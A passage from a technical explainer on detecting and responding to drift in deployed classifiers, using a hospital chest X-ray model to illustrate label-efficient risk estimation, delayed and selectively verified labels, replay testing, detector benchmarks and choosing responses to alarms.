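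$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\bigr)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)-\eta\,\ell\bigl(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\tilde y$ is the second model's label, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on that model.

Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 160 of 2,000 images without true labels (8%). Among 200 images with true labels, the classifier is wrong on 24 (12%), and the second model disagrees with it on 14 (7%). With $\eta=1$, the estimated error rate is $8\%+12\%-7\%=13\%$.

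The estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is, because the two terms that use its labels have the same expected size and cancel. A time-uniform lower bound on the average of these estimates then gives the same guarantee as before, provided the hospital sets $\eta$ using only earlier data. The cancellation requires the images with true labels to come from the same distribution as the others, so the hospital has to choose them at random.

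A good second model reduces the variance but doesn't always shorten the delay, because each estimate can range from $-\eta$ to $1+\eta$ instead of from 0 to 1, and a wider range loosens the bound. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 12% of images, the second model disagrees with it on 10%, and both happen on 8%. With one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the value of $\eta$ that minimises the variance is 0.71, and the variance falls by 46%. By Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula, the delay in the earlier example, where $\lambda$ was 0.25, would rise from about 630 steps to 990. With the best $\lambda$ for each method, about 0.27 for true labels alone and 0.62 for the new method, the delay falls only from about 620 steps to 550.

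Their experiments show gains of a similar size. In one, noise in a stream of photographs gradually increased, and the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free method never raised an alarm. All these tests allowed a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a hospital.

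In another experiment, they monitored a small language model that answered questions. The questions became harder at step 200, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when using true labels alone. When $\eta$ adapted to past data, the average alarm came at step 509 if the weakest model supplied the extra labels and at step 450 if GPT-4.1 did. With the weakest model and $\eta$ fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 528, so the extra labels hardly helped.

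The classifier can also supply the extra labels itself, but this doesn't work if the loss only counts errors, because the classifier's labels always match its predictions. Zhang and colleagues instead used the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the label. The alarm then came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

### Choosing which cases to label

Random labelling is inefficient when only a small part of the input space changes. If the change affects 1% of images and the hospital labels 20 a day, it labels an affected image once every five days on average.

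Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, use some labels on inputs close to past cases where the model made large errors, choosing each past case with probability proportional to its squared error. They use the other labels on parts of the input space that nobody has checked recently. An exponentially weighted moving average then tracks how much the errors vary.

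They tested the method on four simulated regression problems with two to eight inputs, using 20 labels per step and control limits that gave an ARL of 200 steps when nothing had changed. When an abrupt change affected 1% of the input space, splitting the labels equally between the two purposes shortened the delay by 38.62% on average compared with random labelling. For a region this small, using 80% of the labels near past errors usually shortened the delay further. In the problem with eight inputs, the 80% split detected a change of three noise standard deviations after 19 steps, or about 380 labels. A change of one standard deviation took 110 steps to detect, which is not much better than the average of 200 steps before a false alarm.

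The method can request a label for almost any point in the input space, but a hospital can label only the X-rays it has taken. The hospital would have to look for real images similar to past errors, probably by comparing embeddings, and these simulations did not test that version.

Targeted labels also give a misleading overall error rate. Suppose the error rate is 40% in the affected 1% of images and 5% elsewhere, and half of the labels go to the affected images. The error rate among labelled images is then 22.5%, but the overall rate is $0.01\times40\%+0.99\times5\%=5.35\%$. The hospital can estimate the overall rate by weighting each labelled image by the inverse of its chance of selection. It is simpler to reserve some randomly chosen labels for the overall harm test and use the rest to search for local failures. The overall rise here is well within the two-point tolerance, so the hospital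 would need a separate tolerance for small groups to classify the failure as harmful.

### When labels arrive late

When labels arrive late, the detection delay grows by the full wait. Solozobov calls this wait a "blind period" and reports that it lasts days or weeks in card fraud, months to years in insurance, and sometimes years in clinical prediction.

With 300 labels a day arriving three weeks late, the e-detector raises an alarm about 25 days after the error rate jumps to 12%. Collecting the 1,240 labels it needs takes only about four of those days, and the rest is the three-week delay. To avoid the delay, the hospital could ask a radiologist to label 20 of each day's images, chosen at random, on the same day. The table compares the two approaches, using the same threshold and the best bet for each change.

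| Error rate after the change | All labels, three weeks late | 20 labels a day, without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25 days | 62 days |
| 30% | 21 days | 3 days |

The small prompt sample detects a severe failure much faster than the full set of late labels, but it detects a moderate one more slowly, so there is a good case for monitoring both. A radiologist's reading can differ from the final diagnosis, so the reference images for the prompt sample also need labels from radiologists' readings.

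A delay that is unrelated to whether the prediction was right only postpones the alarm. If errors take longer to confirm than correct predictions, the classifier will look more accurate on recent data than it is. In the earlier fraud example, the bank normally missed 200 fraudulent payments a week, and 700 after the fraudsters adapted. If customers report 60% of missed fraud within two weeks, the bank knows of only 420 of the 700 at that point. It should compare this with 60% of the usual 200, which is 120, rather than with the full 200. This comparison works only while customers report fraud as quickly as before. The bank could instead wait until nearly all the reports have arrived, and Solozobov notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more.

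### When verification decides which labels arrive

Some labels never arrive, and which ones are missing often depends on the classifier's predictions. Suppose the hospital orders follow-up tests for every patient the classifier flags, but for only 10% of the others. Statisticians call the resulting error in performance estimates *verification bias*, and machine-learning researchers call the problem *selective labels*.

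Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier normally detects 40 of them. The hospital confirms all 40 but only about one of the ten missed cases, so the classifier appears to detect $40/41=98\%$ of pneumonia cases when it actually detects 80%. If the classifier deteriorates and detects only 30, the hospital confirms those 30 and about two of the 20 missed cases. The true detection rate has then fallen by 20 percentage points, to 60%, but the apparent rate has fallen by only about four, to $30/32=94\%$.

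None of the tests above corrects for this automatically. A confidence bound computed from verified patients applies only to those patients, and prediction-powered monitoring would use an unrepresentative sample to correct the second model's labels.

If the hospital randomly chooses which 10% of unflagged patients to verify, it can count each case found among them ten times. The two confirmed misses then stand for 20, and the estimate is $30/(30+20)=60\%$, which is correct. If doctors instead test the patients who come back feeling worse, missed cases are more likely to be verified than other unflagged patients, and a weight of ten would exaggerate the number missed. A bank has a similar problem with blocked payments, since it may never learn which were legitimate unless it lets a small random share through.

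The corrected estimate is noisy because it depends on few confirmed misses. With 1,000 patients, the random sample contains two misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With 10,000 patients, or about a month of X-rays, it contains about 20 if the classifier detects 60% of cases and about 10 if it detects 80%. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two detection rates apart.

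## Testing a monitor before relying on it

The thresholds in earlier sections depend on assumptions about normal variation, for example that days are independent or that the seasonal baseline is accurate. The hospital can check these assumptions by running the complete monitor on its own past data before any alarm reaches staff. Running it on unaltered data shows how often it raises false alarms. The hospital can then add artificial changes to the data to measure how long the monitor takes to detect them and how often it misses them.

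### Replaying a normal year

The hospital feeds its stored X-rays to the monitor in the order it took them. It adds each label on the day the label arrived, because otherwise a detector that uses errors would seem three weeks faster than it is. The hospital chooses all settings using earlier data. With two years of records, it can fit the baseline and threshold to the first year and replay the second. The replay should cover at least one full year, since a monitor that gives no false alarms from April to September may still give one every winter. After each alarm, the hospital restarts the detector so that one unusual week doesn't count as seven alarms.

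The replayed year probably contains some real changes. Before the replay, staff should list every machine replacement, software update and new ward, then separately count the alarms that soon follow one of these events. A long list makes this test too lenient. If any alarm in the 14 days after an event is attributed to that event, 12 events can cover 46% of the year, and nearly half the chance alarms would be wrongly attributed to real changes.

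One year is also a small sample. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, a year without any is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average run length (ARL) as short as 122 days. If the year had two false alarms, the 95% interval for the ARL would run from about 50 to 1,500 days. The hospital would need three years without a false alarm to show that the ARL is at least a year.

### Injecting changes of known size and date

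To measure detection delay, the hospital alters the replayed images from a chosen day onwards, for example by adding the noise of a worn panel. It then runs them through the classifier again, so that the embeddings, predictions and errors change as they would in service. To simulate concept drift, it changes the labels instead of the images. The simulated changes should vary in size and include the smallest one that matters. Their start dates should cover the whole year, because a seasonal monitor may detect a fault quickly in one season and slowly in another.

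Some alarms after an injected change occur by chance. A monitor with an ARL of 100 days has a 26% chance of raising an alarm in any 30-day period when nothing has changed. The hospital can check for these chance alarms by comparing each run with the unaltered replay. An alarm that comes on the same day in both runs is not evidence that the monitor detected the change.

An average delay that leaves out missed changes can be misleading. Suppose one detector finds five easy changes after 5 days and five hard ones after 25, for an average of 15 days. Another finds only the easy ones, and its average is 5 days. A fairer comparison gives the share of all changes that each detector found within 7, 14 and 30 days.

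If the monitor detects 40 of 50 injected changes within 30 days, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. That interval assumes the trials are independent, so it is too narrow if they replay overlapping parts of the same year.

The hospital should also inject changes that don't matter. Badea and colleagues built an exact test of this kind for two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier computes five diagnostic scores $z=Wh+b$ from an embedding $h$ of 1,024 numbers. For any direction $v$ in the embedding, they removed the part that affects the scores:

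$$v_{\text{null}}=v-W^{\mathsf T}(WW^{\mathsf T})^{+}Wv,\qquad Wv_{\text{null}}=0,$$

where $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. If a score were simply $h_1+h_2$, for example, adding 1 to $h_1$ and subtracting 1 from $h_2$ would change the embedding but not the score.

They applied three sizes of this change to each classifier. A monitor based on principal components of the embedding raised an alarm in all six cases, and a monitor of the five scores raised none. They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The embedding monitor detected 97% of these alterations and the score monitor 52%.

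The signals that detected drift more often did not predict harm better. The main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The embedding signals predicted increases in this score no better than a simple average of the increases in other conditions, while the shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor. One embedding signal ranked best for predicting losses in AUROC, so the best signal depends on how the hospital defines harm. Both classifiers performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, so the figures may not apply to a classifier that works well.

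### Comparing with simple monitors

A complicated monitor should be used only if it outperforms a simple one, such as a CUSUM on average brightness or on the share of positive predictions. To compare monitors fairly, the hospital adjusts each one's threshold until all give the same number of false alarms in the replay, then compares their detection delays. Default thresholds are unsuitable for this, as Singh's simulation of drift-free days showed. When false alarms are matched, a simple monitor can do as well as a complicated one, as neighbour counts did in the lead-time experiments on graphs.

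The simplest baseline is a timer that raises an alarm every 30 days regardless of the data. It raises an alarm within 30 days of any lasting change, after 15 days on average, and produces about 12 false alarms a year. A monitor with the same number of false alarms is useful only if it detects changes sooner.

### The KDD 2026 benchmark

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors in a benchmark presented at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. They took seven real datasets, including Electricity, and injected four kinds of change:

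- *Feature filtering* drops every example in which a randomly chosen feature is above its earlier median.
- *Feature permutation* reorders the features, as if a software update had put each patient's age in the field for blood pressure.
- *Class prior drift* drops some of the examples of one class.
- *Label swap* gives one class the label of another and leaves the features alone, so it is pure concept drift.

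Each change had an abrupt and a gradual form. Every combination of dataset and change had 50 trials, and each trial contained one change that started at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream.

They count an alarm as correct if it falls in the *acceptable detection window*

$$[\,d_s-\delta_{\text{pre}},\;d_e+\delta_{\max}\,],$$

where $d_s$ and $d_e$ are the start and end of the change. The allowance for early alarms, $\delta_{\text{pre}}$, was zero because nothing could reveal an injected change in advance. The longest acceptable delay, $\delta_{\max}$, was between 500 and 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset.

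*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of changes that the detector finds. The *F1 score* combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a change starts on day 100 and ends on day 130, and $\delta_{\max}$ is 20 days. A detector raises alarms on days 40, 112, 145 and 160. The two middle alarms are correct, so precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.67. Under this definition, a detector can improve its precision by repeating a correct alarm. The benchmark therefore also reports *episode recall*, which counts all the alarms in one window as a single detection.

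To choose each detector's settings, Cerqueira and colleagues tried 30 random configurations on six datasets and tested the best one on the seventh, so they didn't tune a detector on the data they used to judge it. The table gives average ranks among the 14 detectors (1 is best) for abrupt changes, with average F1 scores in brackets.

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
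|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 (0.24) | 2.7 (0.61) | 3.9 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.37) |
| STEPD | 3.4 (0.26) | 3.7 (0.53) | 4.3 (0.28) | 2.4 (0.33) |
| ADWIN | 4.1 (0.24) | 7.6 (0.27) | 4.1 (0.31) | 7.1 (0.16) |
| GMA | 9.0 (0.10) | 7.7 (0.13) | 8.7 (0.12) | 7.3 (0.15) |
| EWMA | 9.7 (0.09) | 12.9 (0.00) | 9.4 (0.06) | 10.9 (0.03) |
| Page–Hinkley | 13.1 (0.02) | 12.9 (0.00) | 11.6 (0.06) | 10.1 (0.09) |
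| ABCD(X) | 12.7 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.98) | 13.1 (0.00) | 13.1 (0.00) |

SEED and STEPD did best overall, for both gradual and abrupt changes. Page–Hinkley and EWMA were among the worst. SEED and STEPD both track the classifier's errors. STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy, and SEED looks for a split in a window of past errors, much like ADWIN.

ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs. It ranked first on every dataset for abrupt feature permutation and near last for label swaps, which no input monitor can detect. It also missed filtering and class prior drift, although both change the inputs. This is probably because it monitors how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed version, and the examples that remained may have been as easy to reconstruct as before.

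Even the best detectors were not very good. SEED found 58% of the abrupt label swaps. When the swap was gradual, its average precision was 0.23, or about three false alarms for every correct one. A timer that raised an alarm once per detection window would find every abrupt change, but its F1 would average about 0.10 across the seven datasets. Six of the 14 detectors scored no higher than that on abrupt label swaps. GMA, which uses a moving average like EWMA's, had a recall of at least 0.97 and a precision of 0.05 to 0.08, so it behaved much like the timer.

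Some of the misses may not matter. Most of the detectors track errors, and removing half of the data doesn't necessarily make a classifier less accurate. The benchmark counts not raising an alarm as a failure even when accuracy hasn't fallen, but a hospital that wants alarms only for harmful drift would prefer no alarm.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. The main experiments used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning from each new example. Page–Hinkley's F1 for label swaps on Electricity was 0.02 with that tree but 0.78 with another classifier, OzaBoost, close to SEED's 0.82. This makes it hard to accept Cerqueira and colleagues' suggestion that Page–Hinkley has fundamental limitations. After a change, the errors of a tree that keeps learning also rise only until it adapts, whereas a frozen classifier's errors stay high.

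The benchmark's main limitation is that it first shuffles each dataset to remove any existing drift. Shuffling also removes seasonal patterns and correlation between successive examples, including the long runs of identical labels in Electricity. The ranking therefore doesn't show which detectors would give the fewest false alarms on a seasonal stream. Cerqueira and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call for tests that preserve the order of the data.

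They also assume that every label arrives immediately. At the hospital, the first label from after a change arrives three weeks later, when 6,300 X-rays have already passed. The longest deadline for detecting an abrupt change is 2,500 examples, so a detector that uses those labels would always miss it.

### Evidence from real changes

Real streams have the seasonal patterns and correlation that the benchmark lacks. But a field study usually has only one or two changes with known dates, and their sizes are unknown. It also can't measure how many changes a monitor misses, because there is no record of the changes that went unnoticed. The four studies below all replayed stored data.

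Kore and colleagues compared X-rays from two 30-day periods, 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward through the pandemic. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and each day a monitor tested the model's outputs from the latest 14 days.

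*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), an industrial study at Ericsson, used a month of router data to predict network congestion. The most recent study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), monitored two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts.

| Setting | Change | Basis for its date | False alarms | Delay |
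|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays in Mississauga | COVID-19 | Start of the pandemic and the hospitals' COVID-19 admissions | No count given | Some, length not given |
| Records from seven Toronto hospitals | COVID-19 and changes in laboratory tests | Start of the pandemic and known changes in testing | No count given | Shift detected in April 2020, the month after cases began to rise |
| Ericsson routers | Two concept drifts | Attributed to equipment upgrades | Probably about one a month | Not given |
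| X-ray tools at two NHS trusts | None known | – | Impossible to tell from real changes | Not measurable |

An event with a known date may hardly affect the data. Two of the Toronto hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, in February 2015, and the monitor detected no shift. Subasri and colleagues had chosen this monitor because it did best on artificial noise and swapped features. The monitor may have missed a real change, or the upgrade may have barely altered the model's predictions. Dates can also be uncertain: the paper says the use of two other blood tests changed in 2015 and 2018, but it is inconsistent about which test changed in which year.

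The start of the pandemic is better documented, but a study's design can add to the delay in detecting drift. Ten days after a change, only about a third of the images in a 30-day window come from after it. Kore and colleagues found that the classifier's performance hardly changed, but that finding depends on labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports, and they warn that drift can affect such labels too.

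The Ericsson study gives the clearest count of correct and false alarms. Its method, CDSeer, trains a second model on a few expert labels and applies the Page–Hinkley test to the disagreements between that model and the deployed one. In five runs on the same month of data, CDSeer found both drifts every time, using labels for only 0.6% of the data. Its precision was 71.4%, which is consistent with ten correct alarms and four false ones over the five runs. Page–Hinkley with every true label raised no false alarms but found only one of the two drifts. An older method, ECHO, found both with a precision of 14.3%, which implies about 12 false alarms in the month.

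Running CDSeer five times on the same month shows how its random choices affect the results but adds no new drifts, so the comparison still includes only two events. Pham and colleagues also set no deadline for a correct alarm, so their recall can't be compared with the benchmark's. For three public datasets without known drift dates, they ran Page–Hinkley without retraining the classifier and treated its alarms as the true drifts. A high score on these datasets therefore shows only agreement with Page–Hinkley. When they ran Page–Hinkley again with retraining, its own precision on Electricity was 58.3%.

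In the NHS study, no change was known to have occurred. Luis and colleagues used CUSUMs, risk-adjusted for age and sex, to check whether the odds of each finding had doubled or halved. They set each chart's limit by simulation to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They report "limited drift events", but chance could produce a few. A tool that reports ten findings needs 20 charts, which should give about one false alarm on average. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform, so an independent test would be useful.

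They also asked radiologists and radiographers to accept or reject the tools' outputs in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, agreement with the tools rose over time, which may mean that the readers had begun to trust them too much. A hospital that measured accuracy by this agreement could mistake the rise for an improvement in the classifier.

The researchers' results for inputs and outputs come from only one of the two trusts. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late to reanalyse them. A hospital that wants to replay a full year has to set a longer retention period before that year begins.

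## Responding to an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the data have changed, but it doesn't identify the cause, and the right response depends on the cause. Staff should start with quick checks that need no labels, because a fault in the data pipeline or the model would distort every later test.

| Order | Possible cause | Evidence that would confirm it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken data pipeline | Images are missing, duplicated or in a different format, or a stored test image comes out of the pipeline altered | Repair the pipeline and reprocess the affected images |
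| 2 | Changed model version | The version log shows an update, or stored images get new scores | Roll back, or recalibrate the monitor if the update was intended |
| 3 | Known event | The change began on the date of the event and looks like earlier ones | Wait until a fixed date, and keep checking errors |
| 4 | Change of population | The mix of ages or sites has changed, but images and error rates within each group have not | Reweight, and collect labels for groups that are rare in the reference data |
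| 5 | Change in the rule linking images to labels | Similar images now get different labels | Collect labels under the new rule and retrain |

If a harm test has already shown that errors exceed the tolerance, the hospital shouldn't wait to find the cause. It can withdraw the classifier and send every X-ray to a radiologist while staff work through the list. After an alarm on an internal concept, staff also need to run the checks described earlier to see whether the concept, its detector or the classifier's use of it has changed.

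An alarm may have more than one cause. After each repair, staff should rerun the monitor on the stored images from the days before the alarm. If the alarm comes back, they haven't found every cause.

For the last two causes, Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether performance has fallen, then which patients are affected. The hospital would then collect labels from those patients to recalibrate the model. This takes fewer labels than sampling all patients at random.

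Reweighting can mean two things here. After pure label shift, the hospital can correct the predictions directly. If the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 5% to 15%, it multiplies the odds of every prediction by

$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.05/0.95}\approx3.35.$$

One response to input drift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new patients. This affects only the next round of training. The deployed model needs no correction if it is already accurate on each kind of patient.

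### Estimating when the change began

The date of the change helps staff to choose between these causes. If it came a week before a software update, the update didn't cause it. A CUSUM provides an estimate at no extra cost, because its value is the evidence from the best starting point, and that point comes just after the total was last at zero:

$$\hat\nu=1+\max\{i\le\tau:W_i=0\}.$$

In the five-day example used to introduce the CUSUM, the totals were 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 1.8, so the estimated start of the change is day 2. If the chart tracks errors, the hospital should use the dates of the X-rays, not the dates the labels arrived.

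If days are independent and the shift is abrupt, with a size of $s$ standard deviations, a 95% interval for its date extends about $11/s^2$ days on either side of the estimate, even with plenty of data before and after the shift. That is about 11 days for a shift of one standard deviation and 3 days for a shift of two. An update six days before the estimated date could therefore have caused the smaller shift but probably not the larger one.

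When drift is gradual, the estimated start date tends to be late. If a worn panel raises the signal by 0.01 standard deviations a day and the chart's allowance is 0.25, the running total has no upward trend for the first 25 days and will often return to zero. The formula gives a date even when the alarm is false, so the date isn't evidence that drift occurred.

### Finding the features responsible with TRIPODD

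TRIPODD, the method in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, measures how much each feature helps the classifier and tests whether that has changed. Let $R^S$ be the classifier's average loss when it receives only the features in the set $S$ and zeros in place of the rest. Adding feature $k$ reduces the loss by $R^S-R^{S\cup\{k\}}$. TRIPODD compares this reduction in the reference data and the new data, and keeps the largest difference over all sets:

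$$d_k=\max_S\left|\left(R_{\text{ref}}^{S}-R_{\text{ref}}^{S\cup\{k\}}\right)-\left(R_{\text{new}}^{S}-R_{\text{new}}^{S\cup\{k\}}\right)\right|.$$

One of the paper's test cases has three features, each 0 or 1. Before the change, the label is positive if exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. Afterwards, it is positive if $x_1$ or $x_3$ is 1. If the classifier has learned the first rule perfectly and all eight combinations are equally common, its error rate rises from 0 to 25% after the change, because it mislabels the two combinations in which $x_2$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0.

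| Features the classifier receives | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| $x_1$ | 50% | 25% |
| $x_2$ | 50% | 50% |
| $x_3$ | 25% | 25% |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 25% | 50% |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 25% | 0% |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 25% | 25% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

Adding $x_2$ to the classifier when it already had $x_1$ and $x_3$ cut its error from 25% to 0% before the change, but raised it from 0% to 25% afterward. The difference is 50 percentage points, so $d_2=0.5$. The same calculation gives $d_1=0.25$ and $d_3=0, so the change involves $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the experiment, TRIPODD identified exactly those two features, while two methods that compare only the inputs identified neither.

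To set a threshold for each feature, TRIPODD pools the reference and new examples, shuffles them, splits them into two samples and recalculates $d_k$. It does this 100 times and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. With many features, 100 shuffles are too few. For 100 features at the 5% level, the threshold should be the 99.95th percentile, which can't be estimated reliably from 100 values. If the largest value serves as the threshold, each unaffected feature has about a 1% chance of exceeding it, so about one feature in 100 could be flagged falsely.

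The paper's real-data example has about that many features, using 100 words to predict which messages interest a group of readers. The readers' interest switches from space to medicine. TRIPODD picked words related to those subjects, while one of the input-based methods picked words about baseball. This is encouraging, but the example covers only one change, and the researchers judged the words by their meaning.

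A feature that the classifier ignores always has $d_k=0$, even if the new rule depends on it. TRIPODD can therefore show which of the classifier's old cues have become less useful, but it can't find a new cue that the classifier never learned. It also doesn't estimate when the change began. For X-rays, the hospital would have to apply it to named concepts, such as the outputs of a concept bottleneck, instead of pixels.

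### Separating input drift from concept drift

In September 2026, Oda proposed a monitor that measures changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ separately. It trains two classifiers to tell recent examples from reference examples. The first sees only the input $X$, and the second sees both $X$ and the label $Y$. If $Z$ records which of the two windows an example came from, the total information about $Z$ splits into two parts:

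$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X).$$

The first part, $I_x$, measures how well the inputs alone identify which window they came from. The second, $D$, measures how much the labels add, and is zero if the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed. With windows of equal size, the two parts add up to at most $\ln2\approx0.69$.

Suppose a new guideline reverses the label of 10% of images, and each guideline fully determines every image's label. The images themselves don't change, so $I_x=0$. For the affected 10%, the label shows with certainty which window the image came from, so $D=0.1\times0.69=0.069$. Suppose instead that a fifth of recent images come from a new site and look unlike any in the reference. Then $I_x\approx0.075$ and $D=0$.

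The monitor reports "real" drift if $D$ is significantly above a threshold and "virtual" drift if only $I_x$ is. If $I_x$ exceeds 90% of its maximum, it reports that the two windows are incomparable, because they overlap too little to show whether the rule has changed. The hospital would then need to collect more data before deciding.

Oda tested the monitor on 40 synthetic streams, with ten for each of two kinds of concept drift, ten for input drift and ten for no drift. The monitor gave no false alarms, detected all 30 changes and identified the type of each correctly. With no errors in 40 runs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 9%. The bounds for specific errors are looser. For example, only ten streams had input drift, so the upper bound on the rate of misdiagnosing it is 31%.

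The real data came from INSECTS, a set of sensor recordings of insects under controlled temperatures. The monitor detected both kinds of drift at each of the five documented changes. It also showed that three of the periods between changes had nearly the same rule linking inputs to labels, which matches the repeating temperatures. These results support the two measurements but don't give a false-alarm rate for a real stream.

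In Oda's tests, delaying labels by 1,000 examples delayed detection of concept drift by exactly 1,000 examples but didn't affect detection of input drift. If the hospital's guideline and patients changed on the same day, the monitor would probably report input drift within days and concept drift about three weeks later. Staff should treat the first diagnosis as provisional until the labels arrive.

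Oda also measured how useful it is to know which type of drift has occurred. Retraining after concept drift raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one type of stream and from 86.7% to 91.7% on the other. Retraining after input drift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The monitor saved those labels by leaving the model unchanged. But this input drift was nearly harmless, and leaving the model unchanged would be wrong if the classifier did badly on the new inputs, so the hospital still needs to check for harm.

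### Resetting the monitor

If the alarm was false, or if staff have repaired the pipeline, the hospital can reset the detector to zero and keep its reference data. If the hospital has accepted a lasting change, it needs new reference data from after the change, and getting the date of the change wrong can spoil those data. Suppose the daily signal rises by one standard deviation, and the new 30-day reference includes ten days from before the rise. The new baseline is then too low by a third of a standard deviation. An upward CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 6.9 would run for an average of about 200 days before a false alarm, instead of 6,400.

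Retraining disturbs the monitor even more, because the new model gives different outputs for the same images. The hospital has to do three things:

- It has to rebuild the reference from examples that the new model was not trained on. After an alarm, TRIPODD takes 1,000 new examples, trains on the first 800 and keeps the other 200 as its reference.
- It has to recalibrate the thresholds. If retraining lowers the error rate from 5% to 3%, a chart with the old baseline would treat a later return to 5% as normal.
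- It has to find the concept directions again, as it would after any update to the model.

The hospital can do most of this before release by running recent stored images through the new model. Otherwise it may have to wait weeks for a usable baseline, just when a new model most needs monitoring.

Frequent resets can hide slow drift, just as a moving reference can, so the hospital should occasionally compare new data with the original reference, running the current model on both.

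Resets also affect the false-alarm guarantee. A detector with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has up to another 5% chance after every restart. Oda suggests making the allowance for restart $r$ proportional to $1/r^2$. For a total of 5%, the first three periods then get about 3.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%. Detectors designed for an average run length don't need this division, because their guarantee already allows for repeated false alarms.

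### Classifiers that update themselves

Some classifiers learn from every new label without waiting for an alarm. After a change, their errors rise briefly and then fall as they adapt, so a detector that accumulates errors may never reach its threshold. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (October 2026), Minato, Popineau and colleagues measured this effect in an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Each tree keeps learning, and the forest replaces a tree when an internal detector finds drift in its errors.

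The same streams were replayed with different parts of the updating switched off. Learning in the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.71%. But that first replacement made changes much harder to detect. When the error rate rose by 33 percentage points and the CUSUM threshold was 50, the detector found 49 of 100 changes with no replacements, 18 with one replacement and none with normal updating.

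Larger changes can be harder to detect, because the forest adapts to them faster. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. After a 50-point rise, the CUSUM needs about 50 examples at the higher error rate to reach 25. The forest usually recovered before then, and the CUSUM peaked at about 19 on average.

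Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem if the classifier makes errors in normal conditions. The forest then sometimes replaces a good tree with a poorly trained one, and the extra errors cause false alarms. On an INSECTS stream with only one change, Page–Hinkley raised 86 alarms with the forest and 7 with an ordinary tree.

Minato and colleagues tried two alternatives on 1,080 simulated financial streams, where Page–Hinkley with the adaptive forest had detected no changes:

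- ADWIN, which compares averages within a window, detected 1,063 changes with the adaptive forest. However, the classifiers made no errors before the change in these streams, and ADWIN did badly on the INSECTS stream above.
- Page–Hinkley detected 913 changes when the forest had no internal detectors and never replaced its trees. The drawback is lower accuracy, by about 24 percentage points after the most severe change in another experiment.

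The hospital can avoid that loss by using the updating classifier for predictions and a frozen copy for monitoring. The copy's errors remain high after a harmful change, so the evidence keeps growing. The hospital would replace the copy after each change it accepts. It could also monitor the inputs directly, though this can't detect pure concept drift. The number of replaced trees is a weaker signal, since the forest replaced one about every 170 examples even when nothing had changed.

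The main experiments used abrupt changes, tree-based classifiers and immediate labels. Minato and colleagues leave open whether neural networks that keep learning erase the evidence of drift in the same way. A classifier whose labels arrive weeks late can't adapt as quickly, so its errors would stay high for longer.

### Choosing actions under a fixed budget

Even with a likely diagnosis, the hospital has limited money and radiologists' time. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a program called Drift2Act that chooses among seven actions. It assigns each a cost in arbitrary units:

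| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Request a label | 0.05 per label |
| Recalibrate the probabilities | 0.2 |
| Hand uncertain cases to a person | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1 |
| Roll back to an earlier model | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |

The program estimates the probability $b(d)$ of each diagnosis $d$: no drift, input drift, concept drift or drift in a subgroup. It scores an action $a$ by its expected benefit minus its cost,

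$$\sum_d b(d)\,G(d,a)-\lambda c(a),$$

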